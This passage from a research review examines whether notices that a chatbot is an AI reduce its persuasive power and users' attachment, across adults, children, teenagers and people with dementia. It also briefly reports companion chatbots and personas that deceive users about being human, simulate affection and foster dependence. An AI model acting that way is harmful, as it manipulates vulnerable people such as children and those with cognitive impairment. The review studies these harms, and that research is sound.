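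*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a similar effect from a different warning. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT, which had instructions to correct it. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the control group and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. Those people also wrote and argued more.

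In that experiment, the warning made people more resistant to accurate information. An intent disclosure could do the same, since people would learn from it that a chatbot is meant to persuade them but not whether its claims are accurate. Requiring one would make chatbots that encourage vaccination less persuasive, along with those that spread propaganda.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result is still the best evidence for Oduro's view that a notice should disclose more than the fact that people are talking to an AI. But it would be difficult to apply to companion chatbots. The experiment's chatbot had a single written goal, which the card could quote. A companion's operator might instruct it only to be warm and attentive, even after designing the whole service to keep people talking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They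 also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the disclosures. Nobody seems to have tested intent disclosures on companion users.

### People who did not already know

If a label fails only because people already know they are dealing with an AI, it should work on people who don't know. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, in which 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message about a policy. Of those who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure.

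The label crediting the message to an "expert AI model" was therefore new information to most people who saw it, and nearly 95% believed it. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, but the label changed that effect by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to one crediting a human expert, although this was one of several subgroup comparisons and only just reached statistical significance.

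Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, reached a similar result with live conversations. Each of their 955 participants believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that most experts reject, and a chatbot argued against it. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Participants' confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims, with no significant difference between the two groups. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the "expert" group clearly took their partner for a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

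But the label mattered when *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Participants who knew that their partner was an AI became about 7 points less confident in their theory, while those who believed it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker became about 13 points less confident. The second group also rated their partner as more neutral, which may explain the larger drop.

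The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but the AI group had no equivalent doubters to exclude. Among the 554 people left in the analysis, those in the human-label group may therefore have been unusually trusting. The excluded people were similar in age, education and initial belief to those who stayed, but that doesn't show they were equally trusting. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is speaking when the subject is their health, and that people have become warier of AI since the earlier study. If so, labels may become more influential as attitudes to AI worsen.

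Most of this evidence suggests that a fact-based argument is about equally persuasive whether people attribute it to a human or a machine. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a review by Huang and Wang with similar results. Across 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, although AI was worse at changing what people said they intended to do.

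A label can matter more when the origin of the content is part of the evidence. A picture of a flood is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph, while the soundness of an argument about taxes doesn't depend on who wrote it. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

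### Closeness, dating and sales

Companion chatbots offer company more than arguments, so experiments on closeness are more relevant to them. In two overlapping German studies by Kleinert and colleagues, with 492 participants in all, an AI label weakened participants' bond with an unseen partner but did not prevent it.

In one of these studies, everyone believed their partner was human. After answering intimate questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, participants felt closer to a language model (4.48 on the nine-point scale) than to a real person (3.85). After small talk, the difference between the model (3.82) and real people (4.33) was not statistically significant.

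Kleinert and colleagues measured these effects with partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting aside what other factors explain. The model's advantage after intimate questions accounted for 3.0% of the variation in closeness, and the AI label, tested in the other study, accounted for 1.5%. Both effects are small. The label lowered closeness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly as much as the intent disclosure lowered persuasion.

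The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The data don't quite establish this, because the test of whether the label changed the size of the AI's advantage over real people was not significant (p = .155). The safer conclusion is that people feel slightly less close to a partner they believe is an AI, whether a person or an AI wrote the answers.

Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, showed 307 people ten answers from a possible partner's dating profile, all written by a model. Labelling the partner as human or AI made no significant difference to participants' intimate interest or feelings of closeness. How good and how human the answers seemed mattered more. One possible reason the result differs from that for the German students is that these participants only rated answers, while the students also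 wrote their own, and wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI. The label may have led the students to put in less effort and so feel less close.

The best-known evidence that disclosure matters is a field experiment, reported by Luo and colleagues in 2019, in which telling customers that the caller was a chatbot sharply cut purchases. Few people at that time had held a fluent conversation with a machine, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how people would respond in 2026. Other early findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. In another, disclosure made the source seem less competent but did not change whether people intended to use its advice.

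In the sales experiment, customers could hang up on learning that the caller was a chatbot. Most later studies could not measure this kind of response. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, for example, had to complete at least two rounds, and the researchers acknowledge that their design cannot show whether disclosure stops people from engaging in the first place. A notice might therefore protect people mainly by helping them avoid conversations they don't want. That would help someone who receives an unexpected message more than someone who has deliberately downloaded a companion chatbot.

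### Why the results differ

| Study | What people believed without an AI label | Outcome | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 98% said it was an AI | Policy views after a chat | None beyond about 2 points out of 100 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 31% thought an AI wrote it | Policy views after a message | None detected |
| Boissin and colleagues | Told "expert"; 21% suspected an AI | Confidence in unsupported beliefs | None detected |
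| Ballot and colleagues | Told it was human; doubters excluded | Confidence in COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Change nearly halved |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Told it was human | Closeness after personal questions | 0.45 points lower out of 9 |
| Szczuka and colleagues | Told it was human | Closeness and intimate interest from a profile | None detected |

Prior knowledge that they were dealing with an AI can explain why the label had no effect on participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but not why labels had no effect on readers who had thought a human wrote the message. The type of decision must matter too. People can judge whether an argument is sound without considering who made it, but they have more reason to care whether a partner is human when deciding how close to feel to them. Kind words can still be pleasant either way.

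By the same logic, a label should matter most when a decision makes sense only if the other party is human, such as travelling to New York to visit a woman. An adult who understood and believed that Billie was software would have had no reason to make the trip, however much he liked the messages. The case for a notice is strongest for decisions like this, but none of these experiments measured one, and it would be hard to do so ethically.

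### Who is missing from the experiments

A label could also help a few people a lot while barely changing the average. About 2% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's control group thought they had talked to a human or weren't sure. Suppose the same proportion of the labelled group would have been mistaken or unsure without the label, and that the label corrected them all and removed all of the chatbot's influence on them. The group's average shift would have fallen by only 0.25 points (0.02 × 12.6), far too little for the experiment to detect. For the average to fall by 3.7 points in this way, 29% of the group would have had to be mistaken or unsure without the label.

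Almost everyone in the sample knew they were talking to a chatbot. For such people, a plain AI label seems to offer little or no protection from persuasion. The result is weaker evidence about adults who have been deceived, so it is no reason to withhold a notice from them. It is also less certain that a label does as little against dependence that develops over months, because these experiments measured reactions to a brief encounter.

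Most of the adults in these studies could follow instructions and answer questionnaires. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr screened out 109 people, and only 207 of their 1,500 participants were 65 or over. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people with some experience of chatbots. Kleinert and colleagues studied students aged 18 to 35 and excluded anyone undergoing neurological or psychiatric treatment. These choices are sensible for getting reliable answers, but they exclude many of the people least able to use a notice. The studies also did not include children, who need studies of their own.

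The 97.8% recall rate comes from people who had passed a screening test and seen the label minutes earlier. Someone with dementia might have failed the screening, or forgotten the label before the end of the chat. To find out whether a notice works for such users, researchers would have to recruit them deliberately and test what they still understood hours or days later.

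## Can children and teenagers make use of the notice?

To make use of a notice, a child must be able to say that a chatbot is not a person and understand what follows from that, for example that it can't feel lonely when the child logs off. The child must also act on this understanding when the chatbot's messages are warm, perhaps by logging off anyway. Researchers have mostly measured whether children can say what a chatbot is, which takes a single question. They know less about what children understand by their answer, and least about whether children act on that understanding.

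### What young children believe about chatbots

Young children are poor at detecting AI for themselves. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) showed 37 American children aged 6 to 10 texts and pictures from a "SmartBot" and from a human teacher, then asked them which of the two had produced each of 128 short texts and pictures. The children were right 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while 49 adults were right 59% of the time on the same task. The children chose the teacher more often, especially for faces, although the experimenter had told them that exactly half the items came from the SmartBot.

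The AI items came from older models such as Gemini 1.0, and items from newer models would probably be harder to spot. A notice can therefore give a child information they are unlikely to work out from the messages alone.

Nearly all the children (94.6%) said the SmartBot was not alive, but about half said it could think for itself. Langer and colleagues combined four questions into a score for agency, the capacity to think and choose, and found no significant difference between the SmartBot (0.43 out of 1) and the teacher (0.46). On four questions about experience, such as whether each had feelings or friends, the SmartBot scored 0.26 and the teacher 0.54. The children seem to have distinguished the teacher from the SmartBot more by the ability to feel than by the ability to think.

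The teacher's scores are suspiciously low, though. People are alive, have feelings and can take offence, so a child who understood the questions should have scored her close to 1 for experience. Perhaps the children thought of Ms. Shelby as a character in a game. The study is better evidence that children distinguish people from AI than of how many children hold any particular belief.

The researchers did not measure trust directly. The closest question was whether the SmartBot always gives correct information, and only 21.6% of the children said yes. That is mildly reassuring, but a child can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still believe what it has just told them.

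Adults also sense something human in these systems. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 49 children aged 7 to 12 and 68 adults, mostly of college age, read sentences to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and were then asked whether it seemed like a real person. About half of each group answered at least "a little". The researchers found no difference between the ages, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. The result suggests that children do not simply grow out of this impression. The question was about what Alexa seems like, though, so someone could answer "a little" while knowing that it is software.

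Children of 5 and 6 may go further. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 children make up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda that ran on GPT-4. Only two had used an AI chatbot before. On scales from 0 to 5, the children gave Fluffo an average of 4.44 for knowing and learning, 4.00 for seeing and hearing, and 3.57 for emotions, compared with 4.86 for their parents' emotions.

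A score of 3.57 means that the average child agreed with most of the questions about Fluffo's emotions, whereas only a fifth of the older children thought the SmartBot had feelings. Age and the differences between the two products may each explain part of this gap. The SmartBot only produced texts and pictures. Fluffo had an expressive face, greeted each child by name and supposedly lived in the nearby mountains, so a child who said Fluffo could be sad may have been describing a character in a story.

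Most notices, like New York's, tell users that they are not communicating with a human, but a child who believes in Fluffo, the talking red panda, already accepts that. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found ten in which children treated openly non-human characters, including a tree and an emu, as social beings. To correct this kind of belief, a notice would have to explain that the character has no feelings and is not alive.

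Even an accurate explanation may not displace the belief. Eight of the studies describe what Jayathilake and Ma call "dual consciousness", in which a child may say that a chatbot is "programmed by humans" and then ask whether it is happy. The two reviewers interpret this as a willing suspension of disbelief, like that of a child who talks to a puppet while knowing it is a puppet. This is harmless in a storytelling game but more worrying if the child keeps a secret from a parent for fear of upsetting the chatbot.

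The review found evidence that children recognise a chatbot's disclaimers, such as "As an AI language model", but only at primary school age and above. This finding rests on two studies, and few of the review's 35 studies included children under six, so nobody can say with confidence when the ability appears. Most of the studies also observed children for only one or a few sessions.

### Explaining that a machine has no feelings

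Experiments with robots come closer to testing a notice for young children. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, researchers introduced a robot to young children as either a machine or a social being before a ten-minute game. The introduction only subtly changed where the children looked, though more parents in the "social" group said their child had been talkative and less shy.

Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, suspected that such explanations had left out the important fact that the robot has no mind. Children can accept that people built a robot and still think it has a mind, so the researchers tested what happened when an adult told them directly that it did not.

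In one experiment, 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 played and talked with Nao, a small humanoid robot, for about 12 minutes. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. Half the children heard general remarks about topics such as fairy tales and football. The others heard that Nao could not think, had no favourite colour and "doesn't feel anything". The experimenter also turned Nao round to show that it would carry on talking with its back to the child. Nao said and did the same things in both groups.

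The explanations had a large effect on what the children said about the robot. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that Nao was alive fell from 2.95 to 1.79. Their agreement that it could think, choose and have emotions fell from 3.53 to 1.60. Some of those questions closely matched what the experimenter had just told the children, so they may partly have been repeating it.

Their relationship with the robot changed less. Trust, which included believing that Nao was honest and could keep a secret, fell from 4.33 to 3.89. Closeness went from 3.89 to 3.75, which could easily be due to chance. Van Straten and colleagues' conclusion that closeness was unaffected is a little too strong, because their figures are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.4 points, almost as large as the fall in trust.

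Children aged 8 and 9 can evidently learn the implications of a robot being a machine, at least for a few minutes. But an adult used about 500 words to teach them, with an interruption roughly every 50 seconds. New York's law requires a reminder every three hours and doesn't require an adult to be there to explain it.

The explanation may have more effect when the machine gives it. In *Transparent robots* (2023), a later experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, the robot told the children that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. They felt less close to it and trusted it less. Their tendency to see the robot as human-like statistically accounted for part of both effects. This gives some support for having a chatbot explain its own limits in the conversation instead of relying on a banner, though a robot that keeps denying it has feelings may also just seem less friendly.

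Lower trust may not change how a child acts. *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age* describes one of the few experiments that measured behaviour. 147 children aged 5 to 12 played a repeated bargaining game with a robot and with another child, and they reciprocated the robot's treatment of them about as much as the child's. Returning a robot's favour does a child little harm, but the same habit could be harmful when a companion chatbot that has been kind for weeks asks the child to stay up and talk. The experiment did not test whether a notice would weaken this habit.

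### How teenagers respond to a warm chatbot

Judgement about chatbots seems to improve in the teenage years. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built chatbots and rated how much they trusted them. Those aged 10 to 13 trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the design warranted, while those aged 14 to 18 were more discriminating. The researchers describe this age difference as exploratory. Some children who had made their chatbot inaccurate on purpose still called it trustworthy, because it worked as they intended.

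Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested how a chatbot's manner affects younger teenagers. They recruited 284 American pairs of one parent and one child aged 11 to 15. Most of the children (94%) had used an AI chatbot, and 58% had used a companion app. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student told a chatbot that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project.

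In the relational version the chatbot expressed feelings and commitment, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the transparent version it was supportive but impersonal, and told the student that "AI doesn't experience feelings". Both versions encouraged the student to talk to the group. The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Children's average rating | Relational style | Transparent style |
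|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Every difference except the one in helpfulness was statistically significant. The researchers' conclusion that children found the two styles similarly helpful is doubtful, because the gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31) and missed significance only in a model that adjusted for the children's background. With this many participants and the reported spread of ratings, a simple comparison of the two averages would have shown a significant difference in helpfulness. Teenagers may therefore find a plainer chatbot somewhat less useful, as well as feel less close to it.

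Among the 253 children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot for themselves and 13.8% the transparent one. Parents, choosing for their child, were more cautious, but 53.4% still preferred the relational style and 28.8% the transparent one. Another 27 children and 16 parents wanted neither. A rule that let parents choose the chatbot's style would leave many children with the warmer, relational one.

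The children who preferred the relational style tended to have more difficulties. On scales where 50 is average and most people score between 40 and 60, their scores for family relationships averaged 46.6, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent style. Their anxiety scores averaged 51.3, compared with 44.9, and they also reported more stress. Their relationships with other children were worse than those of children who liked both chatbots equally. Parents' ratings of depression showed no clear difference.

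The groups' averages were all fairly ordinary, and only about 35 children preferred the transparent style. The survey also can't show whether anxious children seek out warm chatbots or whether using such chatbots makes children more anxious. But if the pattern holds, a plain chatbot will appeal least to some of the children for whom attachment is riskiest, and they may look for a warmer one elsewhere.

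The experiment is limited as evidence about notices because the participants read someone else's conversation and did not talk to a chatbot themselves. A child who rates a transcript 3.62 for closeness is predicting or imagining a feeling.

The other limit is that the transparent version both added a notice and changed the chatbot's tone. Its statement about feelings took up part of one sentence in a 179-word conversation. The rest of the difference came from phrases such as "many students feel similarly" in place of "I care". Even the student's lines differed, with an "awful" day in one version and a day that merely "wasn't good" in the other. Kim, Xie and Yang recommend that chatbots for young people repeat explicit statements about the chatbots' limits, but the study's results can't show that such statements would work without the cooler tone.

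Tone may well have mattered more than information to closeness. When an adult gave the explanations and the robot's behaviour stayed the same, the Dutch children's trust fell by 0.44 points and their closeness by only 0.14. In the American experiment, where the chatbot's manner changed too, the gap was 0.31 points for trust and 0.79 for closeness. The ages, machines and questions were too different for a proper comparison, but the pattern fits the idea that information mostly affects children's trust in a machine, while its manner affects their attachment to it. If that is right, limits on what a chatbot may express, like those in several new state laws for minors, should reduce attachment more than a label would.

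### What advertising disclosures do for children

Researchers have studied advertising labels for much longer than chatbot labels. The closest comparison is sponsored videos by influencers, whom many children come to regard as friends. A label reading "advertising" resembles an AI notice because both give the child a fact that the friendly person or character on screen makes easy to forget.

*It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos*, a study of food marketing on YouTube, describes a model in which children can resist an advert only if they know it is advertising, understand that it is meant to persuade them, and have the ability and motivation to resist. According to the study, children are more impulsive than adults and more sensitive to rewards, so knowing that a video is an advert may not be enough.

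Eisend, Tarrahi and colleagues (2020) combined the results of 61 papers on sponsored content and found that disclosure labels made people more likely to recognise and resist advertising, and lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. The effects depended on the label's wording and timing, whether people were aware of it, and who was in the sample. The analysis was not limited to children.

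The wording seems to matter more for younger teenagers. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* reports an experiment with 406 Dutch teenagers. Those aged 15 and 16 drew on what they knew about persuasion when a label said only that a video contained advertising, but those aged 12 to 14 did so only when the label also explained what the advertising was for. By analogy, "this is an AI" may be enough to make a 16-year-old think about why a chatbot is so attentive, while a 13-year-old may need to be told that the company wants people to keep chatting. This second kind of notice, an intent disclosure, also worked better than a plain label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with adults.

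Attachment can weaken a label's effect. In *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, children who remembered the disclosure were better at recognising the advertising and understanding that it was meant to sell them something. But among children who felt strongly attached to the influencer, this understanding did not make them think less of the brand. Children could become even more attached to a companion chatbot, which adapts to each child, and a label could then have even less effect.

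One experiment raises the possibility that a label can backfire. *What Is Influencer Marketing and How Does It Target Children*, a review, describes a trial in which 151 children aged 9 to 11 watched popular YouTubers promote either an unhealthy snack or a product that wasn't food. Children who saw the snack promoted with an advertising disclosure afterwards ate 41% more of it than those who saw the other product, while those who saw the snack promoted without a disclosure did not eat significantly more.

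This does not prove that the label increased eating, because a significant result for one group that saw the snack and an insignificant result for the other don't establish a difference between the two groups. But the trial found no sign that the label protected anyone. It is also more informative than most of this research because it measured what children did, and a child who could correctly explain the label might still have reached for the snack.

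AI notices are only partly comparable to advertising labels, because a label warns of a motive, whereas a notice describes what the other party is. Advertisers also want a particular purchase, which a child can refuse once, while a child who uses a companion chatbot has to decide each time how long to stay and how much to confide.

### What a notice can do at each age

For children under about seven, a notice on its own probably does very little. Many can't read it, and a child who hears only "I'm not a human" could still think the chatbot is a living panda. The notice may still help a parent in the room, who can explain what the chatbot is and answer questions. When Kim, Chin and colleagues asked children whom they wanted to tell stories with next time, 10 of the 20 who answered chose Fluffo and a parent together, so involving a parent needn't make the activity less fun.

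Children from about 8 to 10 can learn more if the explanation covers whether the chatbot thinks and has feelings, and if someone repeats it. The explanation will probably make them trust the chatbot somewhat less. It may not stop them from feeling that the chatbot is a friend, and nobody has shown that it helps them refuse a request from a chatbot they see that way.

By 11 or 12, most children who use chatbots have probably heard that chatbots are AI. A label can correct the occasional mistake, particularly when a persona claims to be real, but the advertising research suggests that younger teenagers would gain more from an explanation of what the company wants. At 15 or 16, a plain notice may prompt some of them to work that out. For teenagers who are already attached, neither a notice nor an explanation is likely to be enough. A boy of 14, Sewell Setzer's age, might be able to tell a researcher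 that a persona isn't real and still be unable to use that knowledge while talking to a character he loved.

No published trial seems to have given children real conversations with a warm chatbot, varied only the notice, and recorded what they did. To separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the tone, a trial would need four groups, with children using either a warm or a plainer chatbot, each with or without an explanation of what it is. The trial should last weeks, include enough lonely and anxious children to analyse separately, and test what the children remember several days later.

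The main outcome the study measures should be a harmless decision by the child. For instance, the chatbot could ask the child to keep chatting when it is time to join a game with friends, and the researchers could record how many children leave. Giving some children no notice may now be illegal in places such as New York and the EU. Researchers there could give every child the legally required notice and add a fuller explanation for half of them. This design would also be more useful to legislators who have already decided to require a notice and need to know what to put in it.

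## Can people with dementia or other cognitive impairment make use of the notice?

No published trial seems to have tested an AI-identity disclosure on people with dementia. It is less clear whether anyone has tested one on people with a brain injury, an intellectual disability or psychosis. The best evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from research on how people with dementia take in and remember information and from studies of how they respond to the robots and chatbots that carers give them.

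The gap exists partly because researchers need consent. For *User-Centered Design of Companion Robot Pets Involving Care Home Resident-Robot Interactions* (2021), Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues took eight robots and toys to five care homes. They let every resident handle the robots, but collected data only from the 26 who could consent for themselves. This protects people who can't consent, but it also leaves out the residents most likely to mistake a robot for an animal.

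### Trials of chatbots and robots in dementia care

*Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviews 40 studies of chatbots and talking robots, eight of them randomised. The participants were carers and people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a smaller decline that often comes before dementia. The table shows five of the studies.

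| System | Design | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIO, a social robot | Randomised trial | 66 older people with mild to moderate dementia | Gained 3.9 points on a 30-point cognitive test; no clear effect on depression |
| Kabochan, a companion robot | Randomised trial that later withdrew the robot | 103 nursing-home residents with dementia, stage not stated | Carers less distressed by symptoms at week 16; symptoms worse after withdrawal |
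| NAO, a robot that gave memory training | Randomised trial | 52 people with Alzheimer's disease in institutions, stage not stated | More smiling and reaching out; no cognitive advantage over usual care |
| CareCall, an automated telephone service | Not randomised | 80 people with dementia, stage not stated | Less depression and better memory |
| Kiera, a virtual companion | Two-stage feasibility study | Two groups of 10 long-term care residents with dementia | Longer conversations after an upgrade to GPT-3.5 |

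The review's summaries of the 40 studies include no measure of what participants thought they were talking to, though the original papers may. The closest result is from a study of 20 people with dementia, half of whom recognised a role for Anne, an on-screen agent. The obvious way to test a notice is to give two groups the same chatbot, one with the notice and one without. The review would probably have excluded such a trial, because it left out studies that compared one conversational AI with another.

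Researchers running dementia trials of chatbots could easily have asked participants whether they thought the chatbot was human. According to *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI’s Perception as Human*, 31 of 92 people who had used a chatbot called HeartBot identified it as human. That result can't be applied to people with dementia, but researchers could ask them the same question after each session of a trial, and again the next day.

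The benefits in the table matter because a notice that put people off a helpful robot would do some harm. But the evidence for them is weak. None of the randomised results had a low risk of bias, and 26 of the 40 studies had fewer than 30 participants. Chan and colleagues report that Kiera's upgrade made conversations 18 times longer, but they seem to have compared an average of 2 minutes 48 seconds with a session of 53 minutes 50 seconds, which their own table lists as the maximum. Even if conversations did get longer, that could be a sign of pleasure, attachment or both.

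Another study in the review suggests that people with dementia may not be put off by a machine's mistakes. Nursing-home residents, many with advanced dementia, talked to small tabletop robots for nearly 13 minutes on average, even though speech-recognition errors amounted to 78% of the words. The residents may have known they were talking to robots. But if odd replies don't interrupt a conversation, they may not prompt someone to wonder whether a human is replying.

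### Remembering a notice and seeing what it means

Memory loss is the most obvious obstacle. In one small study in the review, eight people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia did exercises with a robot called Pepper. They scored 0.2% on recalling a passage of prose, compared with an average of 55% on the other tasks. The low score may partly reflect how the robot ran the test, and a notice is much shorter than a passage of prose. Still, someone can take an active part in a conversation and remember very little of it.

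People who forget things quickly can still use a notice if they see it when they need it. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person who can retain information only briefly may still be able to make a decision. A man who forgets things within five minutes could use a notice that appears just as the chatbot asks him for money, but not one he saw that morning.

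Research on consent shows that better presentation can help. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Rubright and colleagues gave some people with Alzheimer's disease a memory aid that summarised a proposed research study at a sixth-grade reading level. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with the participants judged more of this group capable of consenting, and the group scored higher on understanding. But the aid did not improve reasoning or appreciation, the ability to see how information applies to oneself.

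A label that stays on the screen works like that memory aid, because the user can read it again instead of remembering it. But the trial also suggests that someone might read the words "this is an AI" aloud correctly without concluding that the woman he plans to visit does not exist. Participants also had a researcher to explain the study, while a chatbot user may be alone. Chan and colleagues add that reading becomes unreliable in moderate dementia, so a notice may need to be spoken as well as written.

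Many people with Alzheimer's disease don't realise how much their memory has declined, so they see no reason to write the notice down or ask a relative to check who is sending the messages. If the notice contradicts their own impression, they may trust the impression. They may also turn down a simpler version of the app meant for people with memory problems, because they don't think they have any.

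Understanding can also change during the day. In dementia with Lewy bodies, alertness and thinking can vary from hour to hour, and many people with other dementias become more confused in the evening. An infection or a new medicine can also cause confusion that lasts for days. A user might therefore understand a notice in the morning but not at night, when they are alone and most want company.

How far this applies to other conditions depends on which of the five steps fails. Someone with a brain injury may understand and believe the notice, then forget it. Someone with an intellectual disability may not know what "AI" means, but may remember once someone they know has explained it. A person with psychosis may read, understand and remember the notice but make it part of a delusion. These are inferences from common symptoms, and individuals vary widely.

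There is little research on mental health chatbots to test such inferences against. Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, found that 24 of 101 articles discussed anthropomorphism and deception, but only 11 of the 101 used empirical methods such as surveys or interviews.

### Residents who take a robot for a live animal

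Robotic pets provide better evidence of what happens when people with dementia mistake a machine for something living. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* (Koh, Ang and Casey, 2021) reviewed nine studies of furry robotic cats and dogs that move and make sounds when touched. Eight of the studies had 296 participants in total, but 236 of them were in studies of older adults living at home without dementia. Another 33 were nursing-home residents whose diagnoses are unknown. That leaves at most 27 people with dementia or early symptoms of it. The ninth study, in supported housing for people with dementia or learning disabilities, did not report how many took part.

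Staff in two of the studies said that some residents took the pet for a live animal. One study had 11 participants with dementia, all of whom needed help with some or all daily activities. Some residents there refused the cat because they didn't want the responsibility. In the study of the 33 nursing-home residents, a man asked for a cage and collar and became frustrated because he felt he had to look after the pet, though he didn't. In a third study, of six people living at home with dementia or early symptoms, the cat's meowing made one person anxious about its wellbeing. Some people were also distressed when it rolled over, because they thought it was falling.

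The same pets calmed and cheered many people. Agitation scores improved among the 11 residents, and relatives in one of the home studies said a participant had avoided moving into residential care. But most of the studies were of poor to fair quality, and these reports don't show what proportion of users were mistaken. Koh and colleagues conclude that the benefits probably outweigh the risks, and advise carers to introduce the pet as a robot and not call it a real animal.

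Care staff often go along with a resident's belief that a pet robot is alive. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews with 22 staff and managers from eight Irish nursing homes, seven of whom had used pet robots with residents. Most supported this practice. One interviewee described a resident who kept getting up to fetch milk for the cat. She risked a fall because she couldn't walk safely on her own, and she became irritated when staff stopped her. Another resident became so possessive that she would not let anyone else hold the pet.

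The Irish study cites earlier research in which people with dementia knew that a robotic pet was not an animal and still wanted to interact with it or look after it. Some scholars call this a voluntary suspension of disbelief, and a notice might only spoil it.

A chatbot user may have fewer clues that they are dealing with a machine than someone with a robotic cat, which never eats and has a switch. Staff or relatives are also more likely to see a resident with a robotic cat than to read private messages on a phone. But a chatbot can answer when someone asks what it is.

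### Three kinds of deception

Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults*, examined a cartoon dog or cat on a tablet. Technicians in Latin America and the Philippines watched the user through the tablet's camera and typed the pet's lines. These users might not realise that a human was there, which is the reverse of Bue's case. The paper relies on one public presentation, interviews with two care providers, and press and online material about the product, so it can't show how common such problems are.

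It identifies three ways in which the product can deceive people with cognitive impairment:

- They may not know that people operate the pet, because nobody told them or because they forgot or did not understand.
- The pet expresses feelings, with messages such as "I love you", that it can't have.
- They may believe that they are dealing with a real pet.

With an AI companion, the first deception becomes not realising that software writes the messages. Most notices address only this one of the three.

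The tablet did have disclosures. The pet introduced itself as "an avatar powered by a team of professionals", and a sticker mentioned audio and video monitoring. The developer told Portacolone that the wording was slightly vague, partly on purpose, so that carers could decide how much to explain. One provider said staff didn't focus on the technology because most users didn't really understand it. A widower who had been a computer expert became very close to his on-screen dog, and reportedly nobody ever told him about the technicians. If a notice depends on carers to explain it, the user may therefore never get a chance to understand it.

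Portacolone and colleagues recommend that products for people with cognitive impairment look like robots, avoid simulated affection and regularly remind users what the product is. They point to research practice, in which investigators keep reminding participants with cognitive impairment that they are in a study. If a participant can no longer understand this, the investigators either involve someone who can decide on the participant's behalf or withdraw the participant from the study. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* (Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues, 2024), a review of 25 papers on robots that coach older adults, similarly recommends renewing consent and repeating information. Both papers base this advice on ethical argument, and neither tested whether reminders work.

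The advice to make products look like robots conflicts with what many users like. In the five care homes that Bradwell and colleagues visited, the most popular device was a realistic cat, and participants liked soft fur and simulated breathing. The residents in that study could all consent for themselves, and researchers had presented the devices to them as robots, so most probably weren't deceived. A rule against realistic designs would deny them features they like to protect other residents.

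### Whether to correct a comforting belief

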